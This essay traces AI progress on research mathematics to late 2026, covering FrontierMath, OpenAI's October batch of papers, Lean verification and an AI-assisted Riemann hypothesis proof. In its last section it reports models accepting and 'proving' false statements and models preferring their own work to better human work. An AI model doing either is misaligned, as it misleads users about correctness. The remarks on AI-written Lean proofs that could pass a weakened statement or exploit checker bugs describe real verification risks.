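FrontierMath (Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. The easiest quarter of the problems are about as hard as olympiad problems, and the hardest would usually require an expert in the relevant branch of mathematics. The problems were new and mostly unpublished, and a typical answer is a large number or a complicated expression that a model is very unlikely to guess.

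The best models of November 2024 solved less than 2% of the problems, even though they could run Python code. In December, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had predicted only 32% by the end of 2026, though he had been more optimistic than most forecasters.

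FrontierMath scores only final answers, so it can't show whether a model could have proved them. Contamination is also hard to rule out completely, because OpenAI paid for the collection and had access to a large part of it, including solutions. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, did hold some problems back.

Open problems largely avoid both difficulties. No solution exists for a model to memorise, and mathematicians want to see the proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that it was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Each carries a prize of $1 million.

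### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 papers on 372 open problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. ChatGPT also worked from a single prompt in GHOSTS, but it had to begin its reply at once, while the new model could work for hours. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive version for consumers.

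Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that three hours of this cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. They also report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of the total. By OpenAI's account, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions make up about 6% of the problems tried.

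The three-hour average seems to cover only the successes. If the failed attempts took as long, OpenAI spent roughly 32 hours of computation for each problem on the list (3 × 4,000/372), which would still be very little for an open research problem.

Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs because a computer can sometimes search for them. One paper is about equations such as

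y² = x³ − 2,

which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. It settles whether an algorithm could decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, if a solution in fractions exists. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The paper is 62 pages long and depends on two other new papers in the release.

This kind of dependence makes a mistake more damaging. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument of one paper, and the other two used that paper's construction. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not a reliable error rate, because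 hardly anyone could have read the rest of the papers in a day.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, complained that OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about its methods. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), he asked whether the model had produced each proof in one go or had revised it with help from Lean, and objected that nobody knew the failure rate. The number of problems tried addresses the last objection, since it implies that about 91% of the attempts produced nothing OpenAI chose to publish. His other objections are still reasonable, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

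### What a Lean check establishes

About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. It would be easy to conclude that the papers with code must be right. Buzzard lists four questions that someone has to answer first, especially when an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
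3. Does the code prove that exact statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

A small slip can make the statement wrong. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A slip that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous, because Lean may then certify a proof of the wrong statement.

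An expert can read Buzzard's example in a few seconds, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600, many of them defining the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. In his view, the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem, because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

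For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before it had finished some of the formal proofs. In mid-November he had no reason to think the remaining code would fail his tests, but in many cases nobody had run those tests.

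Compiling can also be difficult. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he could check it only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in isolation from his files because a program written by an AI could in principle delete them. The fourth question is a realistic concern too, since Lean's developers had found a bug that summer that could have let a false proof through.

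Even if the answers to all four questions are yes, the written argument may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that an AI translating a proof into Lean can replace the original argument with a different one. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that they found the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. The theorem is still true, because Lean has checked a proof of it, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked that step.

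### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. A zero is a number s for which ζ(s) = 0. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis states that this real part is always ½.

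These zeros control how regularly the primes are spaced. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to any number x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the estimate is off by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10¹⁶, the error could be about 10¹⁴ if θ is 7/8, but only about 10⁸ if θ is ½.

AI systems reached the proof after two partial results. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed but made progress on a related problem, as *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros have real part ½, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

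OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The zeros' real parts are symmetric about 1/2, so none is below 1/8 either. Earlier results had excluded only a narrowing region at each edge. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI said it had not used its standard procedure for this proof, so the three-hour average probably doesn't apply.

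Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November after working with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Unlike most of the October results, this proof came from a collaboration between an expert and a model. The August attempt had failed without such guidance, but Anthropic may also have improved Claude since then, so we can't tell from the two attempts how much the guidance mattered.

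The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct and answered all four of Buzzard's questions. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

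The first question was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had checked before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people then compiled the code and got the same result. For the third question, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

To rule out a bug in Lean, they exported the bare proof and ran it through several checkers written in different programming languages, so an error would have to get past all of them. The export contains no code that could run, so nothing hidden in the 17 million lines could interfere. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

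### A proof that nobody has read

The checks establish that the hypothesis is true but don't explain why. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up after more than 250,000 pages. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". GHOSTS graders gave GPT-4 many warnings for rambling in 2023, but the excess then was a few sentences that a user could skip.

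The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people could understand them. A readable proof about Euler's equations, which describe fluids without friction, came first. A readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came second, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came last. On a first look, Tao thought the Riemann proof drew on large parts of modern number theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting its ideas will take years.

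Most mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty, because a new method often helps with other problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. One is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, that improves on the usual one by far too little to matter in practice. He has no doubt that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in the papers could use them to do new things, including some practical ones. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences for this purpose.

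Computer-checked proofs can also be hard for other people to build on. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts in formalization support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language, but fear that doing it as fast as possible would do lasting damage. Axiom's theorem illustrates their concern. The file that states it imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and later projects that use the definitions in that code will inherit any mistakes in them.

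### What still goes wrong

Language models are known to offer proofs of false statements. Rudin's exercise about a compact set A and a closed set B becomes false if A is only closed, but a model that recites the familiar proof may not notice the change. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev tested this in *BrokenMath* (2025) with competition problems altered to be plausible but false. The best model, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never made this mistake on the similar test based on research papers.

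When Astra failed to identify a statement as false, its answer stated that it had no proof, whereas ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost never expressed doubt in GHOSTS. If other models come to report failure as reliably, a model's tone will give users some indication of whether its answer is correct, which it did not in 2023. One model's results on one test can't show that models in general have improved in this way.

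Frieder and colleagues had no error code for invented references, probably because few of their prompts called for any. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented several in its olympiad proofs of 2025. Lean prevents this in formal proofs by rejecting any use of a theorem that is not in its libraries, but papers written in ordinary prose have no such check. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases, so it evidently saw room for improvement in the October papers, but that doesn't mean any of the references were invented.

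The three papers were withdrawn because of a sign error, a mistake ChatGPT also made often in GHOSTS when it moved a term to the other side of a school equation. The October 2026 model must make such errors very rarely, since it wrote hundreds of long proofs that hold up. But a research paper has many more places where one can occur, and a single wrong sign can invalidate the whole argument. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code, so only a careful reader could find such an error in them.

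AI can now sometimes be that reader. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried without AI to prove a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had already spent months studying the draft. According to Torres, Vakil reported within about eight hours that readers had used various AI models to find problems in the proof.

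It is harder to test whether a model can choose what to work on and recognise which results matter. GHOSTS could not measure this because mathematicians had chosen every question. Epoch AI tested something similar in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), using tasks from its own research on AI. All six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on every task. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

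The study's tasks were not mathematical, so it is only indirect evidence about mathematics, but it fits how AI has been used in the field. In the October release, OpenAI gave the model problems that mathematicians already considered worth solving. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, which had interested him since he was a student, and steered the search toward the setting where it succeeded.
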